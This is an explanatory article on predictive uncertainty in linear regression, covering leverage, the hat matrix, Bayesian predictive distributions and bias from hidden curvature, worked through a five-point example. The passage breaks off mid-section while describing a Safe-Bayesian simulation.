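# Predictive uncertainty, leverage and the point forecast in linear regression

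## What a regression forecast is and why its uncertainty raises a question

Linear regression predicts one quantity, the outcome (y), from others, the inputs (x), by fitting a straight line to past cases. A typical use, taken from the University of East Anglia's *Prediction Intervals*, is predicting a baby's birth weight from the length of the pregnancy in days. Regression is the oldest and most widely used prediction method, according to Carnegie Mellon University's lecture slides *Linear Regression as Prediction* (2022).

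A fitted line gives a forecast at any input, even one far from every case in the data. The calculation is the same as for an input in the middle of the data, and the forecast looks no different, but it is much less reliable. Statisticians can calculate how much less reliable it is. Whether a forecaster should then change the forecast is a separate question, and the answer is less obvious than it seems.

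With a single input, the model is

y = a + b·x + noise.

The coefficients are the intercept a, which is the height of the line at x = 0, and the slope b, which is how much the line rises for each unit of x. The noise is everything else that affects the outcome, and it averages zero. The noise variance σ² does not shrink with more data, so a forecaster who knew the true line exactly would still typically miss an individual outcome by about σ. With several inputs, each has its own coefficient and the line becomes a plane.

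A forecaster wants to know the height of the true line at the new input (x*), the values of the explanatory variables for which they are forecasting an outcome not yet seen. Because the true line is unknown, they use a line fitted to a sample of points instead.

### Fitting a line to five points

Suppose we have five cases with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and outcomes 2, 3, 5, 4, 6. The usual way to fit a line is least squares, which picks the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The inputs average 3 and the outcomes average 4, and the calculation starts with each point's distance from those averages.

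| x | y | x − 3 | y − 4 | product | height of line | residual | squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The slope is 0.9, which is the sum of the products, 9, divided by the sum of the squared input distances, 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. A least-squares line with an intercept always passes through the point of averages, so the intercept is 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.3, and the fitted line is 1.3 + 0.9x. The residuals are the gaps between the outcomes and the line. Their squares add up to 1.90, the residual sum of squares, and no other straight line has a smaller sum. For example, the line 1 + x passes through three of the five points, but its sum is 2.00.

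The residuals also give an estimate of the noise variance, which is 1.90 divided by 3, or 0.633. The divisor is 3 rather than 5 because the fit used the data to choose two coefficients. Fitting the line to the points makes the residuals a little smaller, on average, than the true noise, and the smaller divisor corrects for this.

The forecast at an input x is the height of the least-squares line at x. At x = 3 the forecast is 4.0. At x = 10, twice the largest input in the data, it is 1.3 + 9.0 = 10.3.

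As Carnegie Mellon University's slides show, every least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes, and the weights depend on the new input. At x = 3 each of the five outcomes has weight 0.2, so the forecast is their plain average. At x = 10 the weights are −1.2, −0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6. If the last outcome had been 7 instead of 6, the forecast would have been 0.2 higher at x = 3 and 1.6 higher at x = 10. The weights don't depend on how close an observation is to the new input, which the slides call "stupid, but also required to get a straight line".

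The forecaster assumes that the relationship is a straight line. Ting (2025), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, calls such assumptions inductive biases. They guide learning where the data alone cannot determine a single answer, and Ting holds that learning from finite data would be impossible without them. The data provide some check on the straight-line assumption between x = 1 and x = 5, but none at x = 10.

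### From one line to a distribution of outcomes

The line 1.3 + 0.9x fits best, but five noisy points cannot rule out slightly flatter or steeper lines. Bayesian statistics handles this by giving every candidate line a probability. The probabilities before seeing the data are called the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies each line's prior probability by the probability of the data if that line were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. These revised probabilities are called the posterior.

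A card puzzle in the University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian inference and prediction* shows the steps without any regression. One of three cards has a white side and a black side, one is black on both sides, and one is white on both. Someone draws a card at random and lays it on the table, and a black side faces up. How likely is it that the hidden side is white? The prior probability of each card is one third. A black face turns up half the time with the mixed card, always with the black card and never with the white card, so the posterior probability is one third for the mixed card and two thirds for the black one. The hidden side is white only if the card is the mixed one, so the answer is one third. Many people say one half because two cards remain possible, but they forget that the black card is twice as likely as the mixed one to show a black face.

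The last step, from the cards to the hidden side, is the one that matters for forecasting. It takes the prediction one would make if one knew the card and averages it over the cards, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In regression, the candidate lines take the place of the cards. Each line, together with the noise, implies a distribution for the outcome at x*. Averaging these distributions over the posterior for the coefficients gives the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of the new outcome given the data. Its variance, the predictive variance, has one part from the noise and another from uncertainty about the coefficients.

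If we use a flat prior, which favours no line over any other beforehand, and treat the estimate 0.633 as the known noise variance, the posterior for the slope given the five points is a bell curve centred on 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Slopes of 0.65 and 1.15 are therefore both quite plausible. Changing the slope to either value while keeping the line through the point of averages leaves the height at x = 3 unchanged, but the height at x = 10 becomes 8.55 or 12.05.

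The full calculation gives a normal distribution centred on the least-squares forecast. *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (van Ommen, 2014) states the variance of this distribution for this setting as σ²(1 + leverage), where leverage measures how far the new input lies from the data, allowing for their spread. The predictive variance is 0.76 at x = 3 and 3.86 at x = 10, about five times as much. The corresponding standard deviations, which are in the same units as the outcome, are 0.87 and 1.97.

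These variances depend on more assumptions than the fitted line does. Anyone can fit a least-squares line to any data, and with enough data it will usually converge to the best linear predictor, even when the true relation is curved. According to Carnegie Mellon University's slides, the usual uncertainty formulas are exactly right only if the true relation is exactly linear and the noise does not depend on the input, is independent from one observation to the next, and follows a normal distribution with constant variance.

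Some statisticians do not accept the averaging step, and instead plug in the single best line and treat it as the truth. For the five points, that would give a predictive variance of 0.633 at both x = 3 and x = 10, leaving no difference in reliability to explain. The notebook entry *Predictive Distributions in Statistics* (2026) discusses this choice from a sceptical position. It concedes that the Bayesian route to a predictive distribution is far more straightforward than the alternatives, but rejects the idea that a prior represents anyone's real initial uncertainty. It also notes that plugging in ignores the fact that the data could have come out differently, but doubts whether the extra spread in the Bayesian answer gets anything right before the sample is large. That doubt has less force in the linear case than it might elsewhere. Under the four assumptions, calculating the forecast's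 error over many repeated samples, without any prior, gives the same variance as the flat-prior Bayesian method, so the fivefold difference is not an artefact of the Bayesian approach.

### One number from a distribution

A posterior predictive distribution assigns probabilities to every possible outcome, while a point forecast predicts a single number. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that forecasts ought to be distributions because the future is uncertain, but accepts that many situations call for one number, for a decision, a report or by tradition.

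Choosing one number from the distribution requires a rule about which errors are worse than others. A loss function provides that rule by assigning a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. Squared loss is the square of the difference between them, so a miss of 2 is penalized four times as much as a miss of 1, and forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount get the same penalty. Squared loss is the usual choice in research. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology, and found that 177 of the 208 papers that scored forecasts with an average error measure used squared error. In the surveys of businesses that Gneiting collected, squared error was much less dominant, and absolute and percentage errors were often more common.

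The "best" forecast is not defined until a penalty for errors is chosen. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people asked for their best prediction may report a mean, a median or something else, depending on the penalty they have in mind. For now, the penalty is squared loss.

### Should the forecast at x = 10 move?

The fitted line predicts 4.0 at x = 3 and 10.3 at x = 10, and the predictive variance is about five times as large at x = 10 as at x = 3. Should a forecaster change the forecast of 10.3 because it is less reliable?

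Intuition suggests that the answer is yes. The data hold more information about what happens near their centre than at the extremes, which is how the University of Michigan's *STATS 413* explains why regression estimates vary more away from the mean. The forecast of 10.3 is the average outcome, 4.0, plus seven times a slope estimated only roughly from five points. With so little evidence, a forecaster might reasonably move towards a safer number, perhaps the average. Van Ommen states a version of this as a principle for choosing between models: the further a new input lies from the training inputs, the more cautious the prediction should be, which means using a simpler model. For the five points, the simplest candidate would ignore x and forecast 4.0 everywhere, so caution at x = 10 would mean lowering the forecast from 10.3. In some of van Ommen's simulations, methods that took the location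 of the new inputs into account had clearly smaller squared errors than Bayesian averaging over the same models.

However, a forecaster can be cautious without changing the number. Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, extends leverage to Bayesian models and interprets high leverage at a new input as a lack of confidence in the prediction there, because parameter values that the posterior supports give very different predictions. For classifiers (models that assign cases to categories), Plummer suggests a cutoff above which the model should decline to give a prediction. Someone could apply the same idea to the regression line and refuse to forecast beyond, say, x = 8. That would settle whether to use 10.3, but not what the best number is for a forecaster who has to give one.

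The standard reply to the intuition is that the forecast should stay at 10.3. Under squared loss, the best point forecast is the mean of the predictive distribution, however wide that distribution is. The University of Edinburgh's notes conclude that keeping track of the uncertainty doesn't change the guess of someone who cares only about mean squared error, though it may be useful for other things, such as deciding when to gather more data. The mean already accounts for the doubtful slope because it averages over all the candidate lines, including the shallow ones. With a flat prior, a large variance is a reason to expect a large miss, but it doesn't indicate the direction. A slope of 0.65 is as plausible as one of 1.15, so lowering the forecast from 10.3 to 9 would reduce the error if the true line is shallower but increase it if the line is steeper.

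Van Ommen builds a method on the principle of caution, but points out that Bayesian model averaging behaves differently when it has to produce one number under squared loss. It then reports a weighted average of the models' means, and their predictive variances do not affect the result. Van Ommen does not treat this as a mistake, because the probability of a model given the data should not depend on where somebody later wants to use it.

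The disagreement is therefore partly about why someone wants to lower the forecast of 10.3. If the only reason is the variance, the standard reply answers it directly. But the reason may be something that the calculation for the five points left out, such as a belief that slopes as steep as 0.9 are rare, or a suspicion that the relation bends somewhere past x = 5.

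## How predictive variance depends on leverage

The predictive variance in a linear regression is σ²(1 + h*), where h* is the leverage of the new input. Only h* changes between inputs, so the predictive variance is higher at x = 10 (3.86) than at x = 3 (0.76) entirely because the leverage is higher.

### Deriving the predictive distribution

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the noise variance σ² and has a flat prior on the coefficients. Let X be the table of observed inputs, with one row per case and one column per coefficient. For a straight line, X has a column of ones for the intercept and a column of inputs. Let β be the p coefficients (here p = 2) and β̂ their least-squares estimates, which are 1.3 and 0.9 for the five points. The n outcomes equal Xβ plus independent normal noise.

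The probability density of the data under a candidate line depends on the line only through its sum of squared errors, and is proportional to exp(−sum/2σ²). That sum splits into two parts:

sum of squared errors for β = residual sum of squares + (β − β̂)ᵀXᵀX(β − β̂).

The superscript T swaps a table's rows and columns, which makes the last term a single number. The residual sum of squares is 1.90 for the five points and is the same for every candidate. The last term grows as the candidate moves away from the least-squares line. For the line 1 + x it is 0.10, which brings the total to 2.00.

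A flat prior multiplies every candidate's likelihood by the same constant, so the posterior density is proportional to exp(−(β − β̂)ᵀXᵀX(β − β̂)/2σ²). This is a normal distribution with mean β̂ and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Analysis of Linear Shock Compression Data* (Bernstein, Myint and colleagues, 2026) derives this posterior to fit lines to the velocities of shock waves in argon, copper and nickel. For the five points, with σ² = 0.633, the line 1 + x is 92% as probable as the least-squares line, and the horizontal line at 4 is about one six-hundredth as probable.

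The covariance matrix contains the variance of each coefficient and shows how the coefficients vary together. For the five points, XᵀX has the rows (5, 15) and (15, 55), and its inverse has the rows (1.1, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.1). Multiplying the inverse by σ² gives variances of 0.70 for the intercept and 0.063 for the slope, and a covariance of −0.19 between them. The covariance is negative because a steeper line must have a lower intercept to pass near the middle of the data.

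The next step goes from the coefficients to the height of the line at the new input. At x = 10 the new input, written as a row of X, is x* = (1, 10), and the height is x*ᵀβ, the intercept plus ten times the slope. A weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is itself normal. The height therefore has a normal distribution with mean x*ᵀβ̂, which is the least-squares forecast, and variance σ²x*ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x*. The factor that multiplies σ² is the leverage:

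h* = x*ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x*.

At x = 10, the leverage is 1.1 − 2 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 5.1, so the variance of the fitted line's height is 0.633 × 5.1 = 3.23.

Finally, the new outcome is the height of the line plus fresh noise. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the old data, so the mean stays where it was and the variances add up. Given the data, the new outcome is normal with

mean x*ᵀβ̂ and variance σ² + σ²h* = σ²(1 + h*).

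Notes from the University of Edinburgh reach the same kind of result this way. They also mention the alternative of multiplying the two densities and integrating over the coefficients, which takes more algebra. They point out the easily missed assumption that the location of the new input carries no information about the coefficients.

In the formula, the 1 stands for noise and the h* for uncertainty about the line. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) derives this kind of split from the law of total variance, by which a predictive variance equals the average variance of the outcome when the parameters are known, plus the variance of the outcome's mean across plausible parameters. The law doesn't require normal distributions. For the five points, uncertainty about the line makes up a sixth of the predictive variance at x =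 3 and 84% of it at x = 10.

More data reduces only the second part of the predictive variance. If the forecaster had ten cases instead of one at each of the inputs 1 to 5, XᵀX would be ten times as large and the leverage at x = 10 would fall from 5.1 to 0.51. With the same σ², the predictive variance would be 0.96 at x = 10 and 0.65 at x = 3, so their ratio would drop from five to about 1.5.

In many data sets, noise accounts for most of the predictive variance. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) fits a line to Francis Galton's data on the heights of parents and children. At one parental height, the line predicts a child's height of 60.88 inches. The 95% interval for the average height of such children runs from 59.74 to 62.01 inches, while the interval for an individual child runs from 54.13 to 67.63. Those widths imply a leverage of about 0.03, so uncertainty about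 the line adds only about 3% to the predictive variance.

### Distance from the data, allowing for spread

For a line with one input, the leverage formula simplifies to

h* = 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the observed inputs. One can read this off the fitted line when it is written as the average outcome plus the slope times the distance from x̄. The average outcome has variance σ²/n, the slope has variance σ²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², and the errors in the two are uncorrelated. An error in the average shifts the whole line up or down, and so matters equally everywhere. An error in the slope matters in proportion to the distance from x̄, and its contribution to the variance grows with the square of that distance.

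For the five points, the leverage at x* is 0.2 + (x* − 3)²/10, which is 0.2 at x = 3, 0.6 at x = 5 and 5.1 at x = 10. The denominator measures the spread of the inputs, so the same distance from the average gives less leverage when the inputs are more spread out. If the inputs had been −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, the average would still be 3, but the leverage at x = 10 would be only about 1.4.

The leverage also equals the sum of the squared weights that the forecast puts on the five outcomes. Each outcome has independent noise of variance σ², so the variance of the point forecast is σ² times this sum. At x = 10 the squared weights are 1.44, 0.25, 0.04, 0.81 and 2.56, which add up to 5.1, and at x = 3 they add up to 0.2. Forecasts at high leverage are unreliable because they multiply the noise in individual outcomes by large weights, some of them negative.

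With several inputs, leverage also depends on the correlations between them. Ding shows that if the regression has an intercept, the leverage of an observed case is 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the Mahalanobis distance of its inputs from their average. This distance is scaled in each direction by how much the data vary in that direction. A case can therefore have a large D without an extreme value on any single input.

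*The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) gives an example with ten wooden beams. The outcome is a beam's strength, and the inputs are its specific gravity (density relative to water) and moisture content. Denser beams in the sample tend to be drier. Beam 4 has a specific gravity of 0.441 (the sample range is 0.406 to 0.604) and a moisture content of 8.9 (the range is 8.8 to 11.1). Neither value is the most extreme, but beam 4 is the only beam that is both light and dry. Its leverage is 0.604, the highest of the ten. Beam 6, in the middle of both ranges, has the lowest leverage, 0.148.

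In a forecast for a new beam with a specific gravity of 0.41 and a moisture content of 8.8, both inputs are within their observed ranges, so checking them one at a time would show no extrapolation. But the new beam's leverage, computed from the ten beams in the sample, is 0.96, well above that of any of them.

### Observed inputs and new ones

The leverages of the observed cases are the diagonal entries of the hat matrix, H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. The matrix gets its name because multiplying it by the observed outcomes y gives the fitted values ŷ, read "y hat". Hoaglin and Welsch credit the name to John Tukey.

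Each row of H holds the weights for one fitted height. For the case at x = 5 they are −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The last weight is the case's leverage, so called because it measures how much the case's fitted height moves per unit change in its outcome. If the outcome at x = 5 had been 7 instead of 6, the line there would have risen by 0.6, from 5.8 to 6.4.

An observed case's leverage lies between 0 and 1. Applying H to heights that already lie on a line leaves them unchanged, so H multiplied by itself equals H. Because H is also symmetric, each leverage hᵢ equals the sum of the squares of the weights in row i of H. One of those squares is hᵢ², so hᵢ is at least hᵢ², which is possible only if hᵢ is between 0 and 1. If the model has an intercept, the lower limit is 1/n.

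The leverages of the observed cases add up to p, the number of coefficients, so their average over n cases is p/n. For the five points, the leverages are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 2. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any case with more than twice the average leverage. For the ten beams, with three coefficients, that threshold is 0.6, and beam 4 just exceeds it.

If a case has a leverage of 1, the fitted line passes through it whatever its outcome. One of the four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973, which Ding reproduces, contains such a case. Ten of its eleven cases have x = 8, and the other has x = 19. The slope can't be estimated without the case at 19. That case has a leverage of 1, so the line passes exactly through its outcome of 12.50. Each of the other ten cases has a leverage of 0.1.

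The leverage of a new input has no upper limit. For the five points, it is 5.1 at x = 10, 29.1 at x = 20 and 941 at x = 100. An observed case's leverage cannot exceed 1, because the case helps to determine the line it is compared with. If the forecaster observed an outcome at x = 10 and refitted the line to all six points, the leverage of the new case would be h*/(1 + h*) = 5.1/6.1, or 0.84. This fraction stays below 1 however far out the new case lies.

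### Inputs matter, outcomes do not

The formula for h* doesn't use the outcomes, so the leverage at x = 10 would be 5.1 whatever the five outcomes were. When the forecaster has to estimate σ² from the outcomes, changing them multiplies the predictive variance by the same factor at every input. If the last outcome had been 7 instead of 6, the estimate of σ² would have been 0.90 instead of 0.633, and the predictive variance would have been 42% higher at every input.

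Someone designing an experiment can therefore work out how reliable the forecasts will be, relative to the noise, before measuring anything. Hoaglin and Welsch point out that an experimenter who controls the inputs can look for points of high leverage in advance and perhaps change the conditions. Someone who expects to need a forecast at x = 10 could observe outcomes at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 instead of at 1 to 5. This would reduce the leverage at x = 10 from 5.1 to 0.825 with the same number of measurements.

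Leverage also can't show whether the outcomes follow a line. The other three of Anscombe's data sets share the same eleven inputs, from 4 to 14, and have almost the same fitted line, 3.0 + 0.5x, and the same estimated noise. The forecast at x = 20 is 13.0 for all three, with a predictive standard deviation of 1.8. Plots show that the outcomes follow a curve in one of the three, and that a single outlier has tilted the line in another.

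### Leverage as a sample size

Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, convert leverage into a number that doctors and patients might find easier to interpret. The number is how many patients with the same inputs as the new patient it would take for their average outcome to be as precise as the model's fitted value. The average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m and the fitted value has variance σ²h*, so the effective sample size is m = 1/h*.

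For the five points, the effective sample size m is 5 at x = 3, where the forecast is the average of all five outcomes. It falls to 1.7 at x = 5 and 0.2 at x = 10. A single outcome observed at x = 10 would give about five times as much information about the height of the line there as the existing five points do. The predictive variance can also be written as σ²(1 + 1/m), which is the variance for predicting one more draw from a population after seeing m draws.

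Thomassen and colleagues use data on 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom 28 were in shock when they reached the hospital. In a linear regression on age and shock, the effective sample size for the patients in shock ranges from 25.2 to 28.0. So the prediction for such a patient rests on about 28 people, not the full 1,214. Thomassen and colleagues see a paradox here, since patients with rare characteristics have the most to gain from a personal prediction but usually get a less certain one.

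The effective sample size is calculated assuming that the model is correct, and it depends on which inputs the model includes. Adding an input can never lower the leverage of a case, because there is one more coefficient to estimate. For the five points, a regression with no slope would have an effective sample size of 5 at every x, including x = 10, because it leaves out any effect of x.

In logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, the effective sample size depends on the outcomes, through the fitted probabilities, and can rise as the model extrapolates, unlike in linear regression. For some young patients, whose predicted risk of death was close to zero, it was larger than the actual number of patients in the data, 1,214. Thomassen and colleagues call this counterintuitive but say it makes some sense if the model is right, because when risk always rises with age, one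 can be quite sure that a very young patient's risk is close to zero.

### A Gaussian prior, and models beyond the linear one

A flat prior is a special case. Suppose the prior for the coefficients is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with covariance matrix S₀. The posterior is again normal, and its covariance S comes from adding up the information in the prior and in the data:

S⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ².

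The last two steps of the derivation are unchanged and give a predictive variance of σ² + x*ᵀSx*. With a very wide prior, S₀⁻¹ is close to zero and S is close to σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the formula reduces to the earlier σ²(1 + h*).

An informative prior can only reduce this variance. Suppose that a forecaster has a normal prior for the slope with a standard deviation of 0.25, about as precise as the information in the five points, and a flat prior for the height of the line at x = 3. The prior roughly halves the posterior variance of the slope. At x = 3 the predictive variance stays at 0.76, because the slope doesn't affect the forecast there, but at x = 10 it falls from 3.86 to about 2.3. The predictive variance depends on the prior's width but not its centre. The centre affects the mean of the predictive distribution, which generally moves away from the least-squares forecast.

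Plummer proposes a Bayesian leverage, called a hat-value, that covers both kinds of prior and also nonlinear models. To calculate it at an input x, one draws two sets of parameters independently from the posterior and works out the distribution of the outcome at x under each. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and the hat-value is the average of this divergence over many such pairs.

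In the linear model, this average equals the ordinary leverage. Two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart have a divergence of d²/(2σ²). If two lines are drawn independently from the flat-prior posterior, their heights at x = 10 each have variance 3.23, so the average of d² is 6.46. The average divergence is therefore 6.46/(2 × 0.633) = 5.1. With the Gaussian prior in the example above, the same calculation gives about 2.65, and σ²(1 + 2.65) is again the predictive variance.

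For other models, software can estimate the hat-value by simulating draws from the posterior. Plummer fits a non-linear regression that predicts the weight of meat in 2,835 abalone from their measurements. Two abalone have unusually high hat-values. One is recorded as 127 long and 3 high, the other as 91 long and 226 high, and Plummer thinks both are probably data errors. A third has much less meat than its size would suggest, but its measurements and leverage are ordinary.

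### When the noise variance is an estimate

Treating 0.633 as the true noise variance is optimistic, because the estimate has only three degrees of freedom (n − p, the five observations minus the two coefficients). Bernstein and colleagues use a flat prior for the coefficients and a prior proportional to 1/σ² for σ². With the five points, these priors give a 95% posterior range for σ² of 0.20 to 8.8.

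Given σ², the predictive distribution is the normal one derived above. Averaging it over the posterior for σ² gives a Student-t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, the same centre x*ᵀβ̂, and squared scale s²(1 + h*), where s² = 0.633 is the estimate of σ². Its tails are heavier than the normal distribution's because σ² may be larger than s².

Ding derives the same intervals without a prior. The difference between the new outcome and the forecast, divided by s√(1 + h*), follows a Student-t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom over repeated samples. A 95% interval is therefore the forecast plus or minus s√(1 + h*) times a multiplier from this distribution. With three degrees of freedom the multiplier is 3.18, against 1.96 for the normal distribution. It falls quickly with more data, to 2.20 for the 13 argon measurements that Bernstein and colleagues analyse and 1.98 for their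 144 copper measurements.

| x* | forecast | leverage | effective sample size | s²(1 + h*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.76 | 4.0 ± 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.01 | 5.8 ± 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 3.86 | 10.3 ± 6.3 |

The leverage at x = 10 is about 25 times that at x = 3, but the interval is only a little more than twice as wide. This is because the noise in a new outcome adds the same variance at every x, and the width grows with the square root of the total variance. An interval for the height of the line alone would be ± 1.1 at x = 3 and ± 5.7 at x = 10. Knowing the average outcome at x = 10 exactly would therefore remove most of the uncertainty there.

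The variance of a Student-t distribution is larger than its squared scale. With three degrees of freedom it is three times as large, so the predictive variances that fully account for uncertainty about σ² are 2.3 at x = 3 and 11.6 at x = 10, still a ratio of about five. With one or two degrees of freedom the variance is infinite, but the 95% interval is still finite.

### Residuals shrink where new errors grow

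The residual at an input is a poor guide to how reliable the fitted line's forecast is there. For the five points, the forecasts are least reliable at the two ends, yet the residuals there are −0.2 and 0.2, compared with 1.0 and −0.9 at x = 3 and x = 4.

Residuals tend to be smaller than errors on new outcomes, partly because each observed outcome pulls the fitted line towards itself. The outcome has variance σ², the fitted height has variance σ²hᵢ, and their covariance is also σ²hᵢ because they share some of the same noise. The variance of the residual is therefore σ² + σ²hᵢ − 2σ²hᵢ = σ²(1 − hᵢ). A new outcome had no influence on the line, so its covariance with the fitted height is zero and the variance of the error is σ²(1 + h*). At x = 5 the leverage is 0.6, so the residual has variance 0.4σ² and the error on a new outcome has variance 1.6σ², four times as much.

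A forecaster can correct for the pull by leaving out one case at a time, fitting the line to the others and predicting the missing outcome. When the case at x = 5 is left out, the least-squares line through the other four points is 1.5 + 0.8x. It predicts 5.5 at x = 5, so the error is 0.5, compared with an ordinary residual of 0.2. Ding shows that this error can be found without refitting the line, because it always equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, here 0.2/0.4. The variance of the error is σ²/(1 − hᵢ), which equals σ²(1 + h*) when h* is the leverage of the missing case calculated from the other cases. At x = 5 both expressions equal 2.5σ².

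The change of sign can also mislead automatic methods. Fadnavis (2026), in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, points out that a model trained on a regression's residuals to predict the size of its errors will learn that errors shrink as leverage rises, when errors on new cases grow. Fadnavis uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of prediction intervals from the errors on held-out cases and does not assume normal noise. The basic form gives every new input an interval of the same width, but Fadnavis makes the width proportional to √(1 + h*).

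In simulations with constant noise variance, equal-width intervals and intervals scaled by leverage both covered 90% of new outcomes overall. With equal widths, coverage differed by 4.5 percentage points between low-leverage and high-leverage inputs, and scaling by leverage cut this gap to 0.1 points. On a real data set about computer processor activity, the same scaling reduced the gap only from 18.9 points to 18.8. The gap fell to 7.5 points only when Fadnavis also estimated how the size of the errors varied with the inputs.

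## When the variance formula understates the error

The formula σ²(1 + h*) assumes that the true relation is a straight line and that the noise has the same variance at every input. Small departures from these assumptions usually do little harm in the middle of the data, but at x = 10 they can cause more error than the formula includes.

### A bend too small to see

Suppose the true relation is a straight line plus the curve −0.1[(x − 3)² − 2]. At the inputs 1 to 5 the curve adds −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, at most a quarter of the noise standard deviation of about 0.8. These amounts sum to zero, and so do their products with x − 3. The curve therefore does not change the average height or slope of the least-squares line over repeated samples. But at x = 10 the curve adds −4.7.

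The forecast is now biased, meaning its average error is not zero, so its expected squared error is the predictive variance plus the square of the bias.

| x | shift in the truth | squared shift | predictive variance | expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 7 | −1.4 | 1.96 | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| 10 | −4.7 | 22.09 | 3.86 | 25.95 |

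The formula is nearly right at x = 5, but at x = 10 it understates the expected squared error by a factor of almost seven. The gap widens further out, because leverage grows with the square of the distance from the data while the squared shift grows with the fourth power.

The five outcomes give no reason to reject the bend. Adding the curve to the fitted line lowers the sum of squared errors slightly, from 1.90 to 1.84. Bending the line upwards by the same amount raises the sum to 2.24, which is also quite compatible with the data. At x = 10, the height is 5.6 with the downward bend and 15.0 with the upward bend. A standard test for curvature at the 5% level would detect the downward bend in about 6% of samples, barely above its false-positive rate.

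The 95% interval at x = 10 would contain the outcome only about 62% of the time, and coverage is even that high only because the interval is very wide. With ten cases at each input, the predictive variance at x = 10 falls to 0.96, but the shift is still −4.7, so the interval would contain the outcome less than 1% of the time. The test would still miss the bend in about 70% of samples.

A similar problem arises with real lakes. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, plot chlorophyll against phosphorus in US lakes on logarithmic scales. A line fitted to lakes in the middle of the range describes them reasonably well but fails for lakes very poor or very rich in nutrients.

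### Bias and the choice of where to observe

A possible bend in the true relationship also affects where an experimenter should take observations. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, complained that most theory of experimental design covered only sampling error, as if the fitted equation could represent the truth perfectly. They asked what happens when an experimenter fits a straight line over a region of interest and the true relationship is quadratic.

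They scaled the region to run from −1 to 1, averaged the squared error of the fitted line over it, and split the result into variance and bias. Let r be the typical (root mean square) distance of the observed inputs from the centre. For inputs placed symmetrically, the variance part is proportional to 1 + 1/(3r²), so it falls as the inputs spread out. The bias part is proportional to (r² − 1/3)² + 4/45, which is smallest at r = 0.58.

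If the line is exactly right, the experimenter should therefore spread the observations as widely as possible, even beyond the region of interest. If bias is the only problem, r should be 0.58. Box and Draper found that the best r is 0.62 when variance and bias contribute equally, and only 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much as bias. They suggested that, if a designer had to simplify, "it might be better to ignore sampling variation rather than to ignore bias". They admitted that their typical case, in which the two contribute equally, was not a precise notion.

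The same trade-off appears in the running example. Observing at −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would halve the leverage at x = 5, from 0.6 to 0.3. But with the bend, the gap between the truth and the expected line at x = 3 would grow from 0.2 to 0.8.

Box and Draper were concerned with forecasts in a region that the observations surround, but x = 10 is far outside the data. Moving the observations towards x = 10 reduces both kinds of error in a forecast there. Observing at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 lowers the leverage at x = 10 and reduces the shift there from −4.7 to −1.7. The bend also adds 16 times as much to the residual sum of squares, so the experimenter is more likely to notice it.

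### Noise that varies with the input

Uneven noise does not bias the least-squares forecast, but it makes the formula give the wrong variance for the forecast error. Suppose the true relation is a line and the noise standard deviation is proportional to x, with the average noise variance over the five inputs still 0.633. The noise variance is then 0.06 at x = 1, 1.44 at x = 5 and 5.75 at x = 10.

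The line is also more uncertain at x = 10, because the forecast there puts its largest weight, 1.6, on the noisiest outcome. The variance of the line's height there is 4.59, compared with 3.23 under constant noise. Adding the variance of the noise in the new outcome gives a total of 10.3, about 2.7 times the formula's 3.86. At x = 1 the formula overstates the variance, giving 1.01 when the true value is 0.19.

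In Bayesian regression with many coefficients, uneven noise can also spoil the forecast itself. In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) extended earlier work by Grünwald and van Ommen. They simulated 50 cases in which the outcome was pure noise around zero. For each case they tossed a fair coin, and on tails they replaced both the input and the outcome with exactly zero. The true relation is a flat line at zero, and about half the points lie exactly on it, which ought to make it easier to find.

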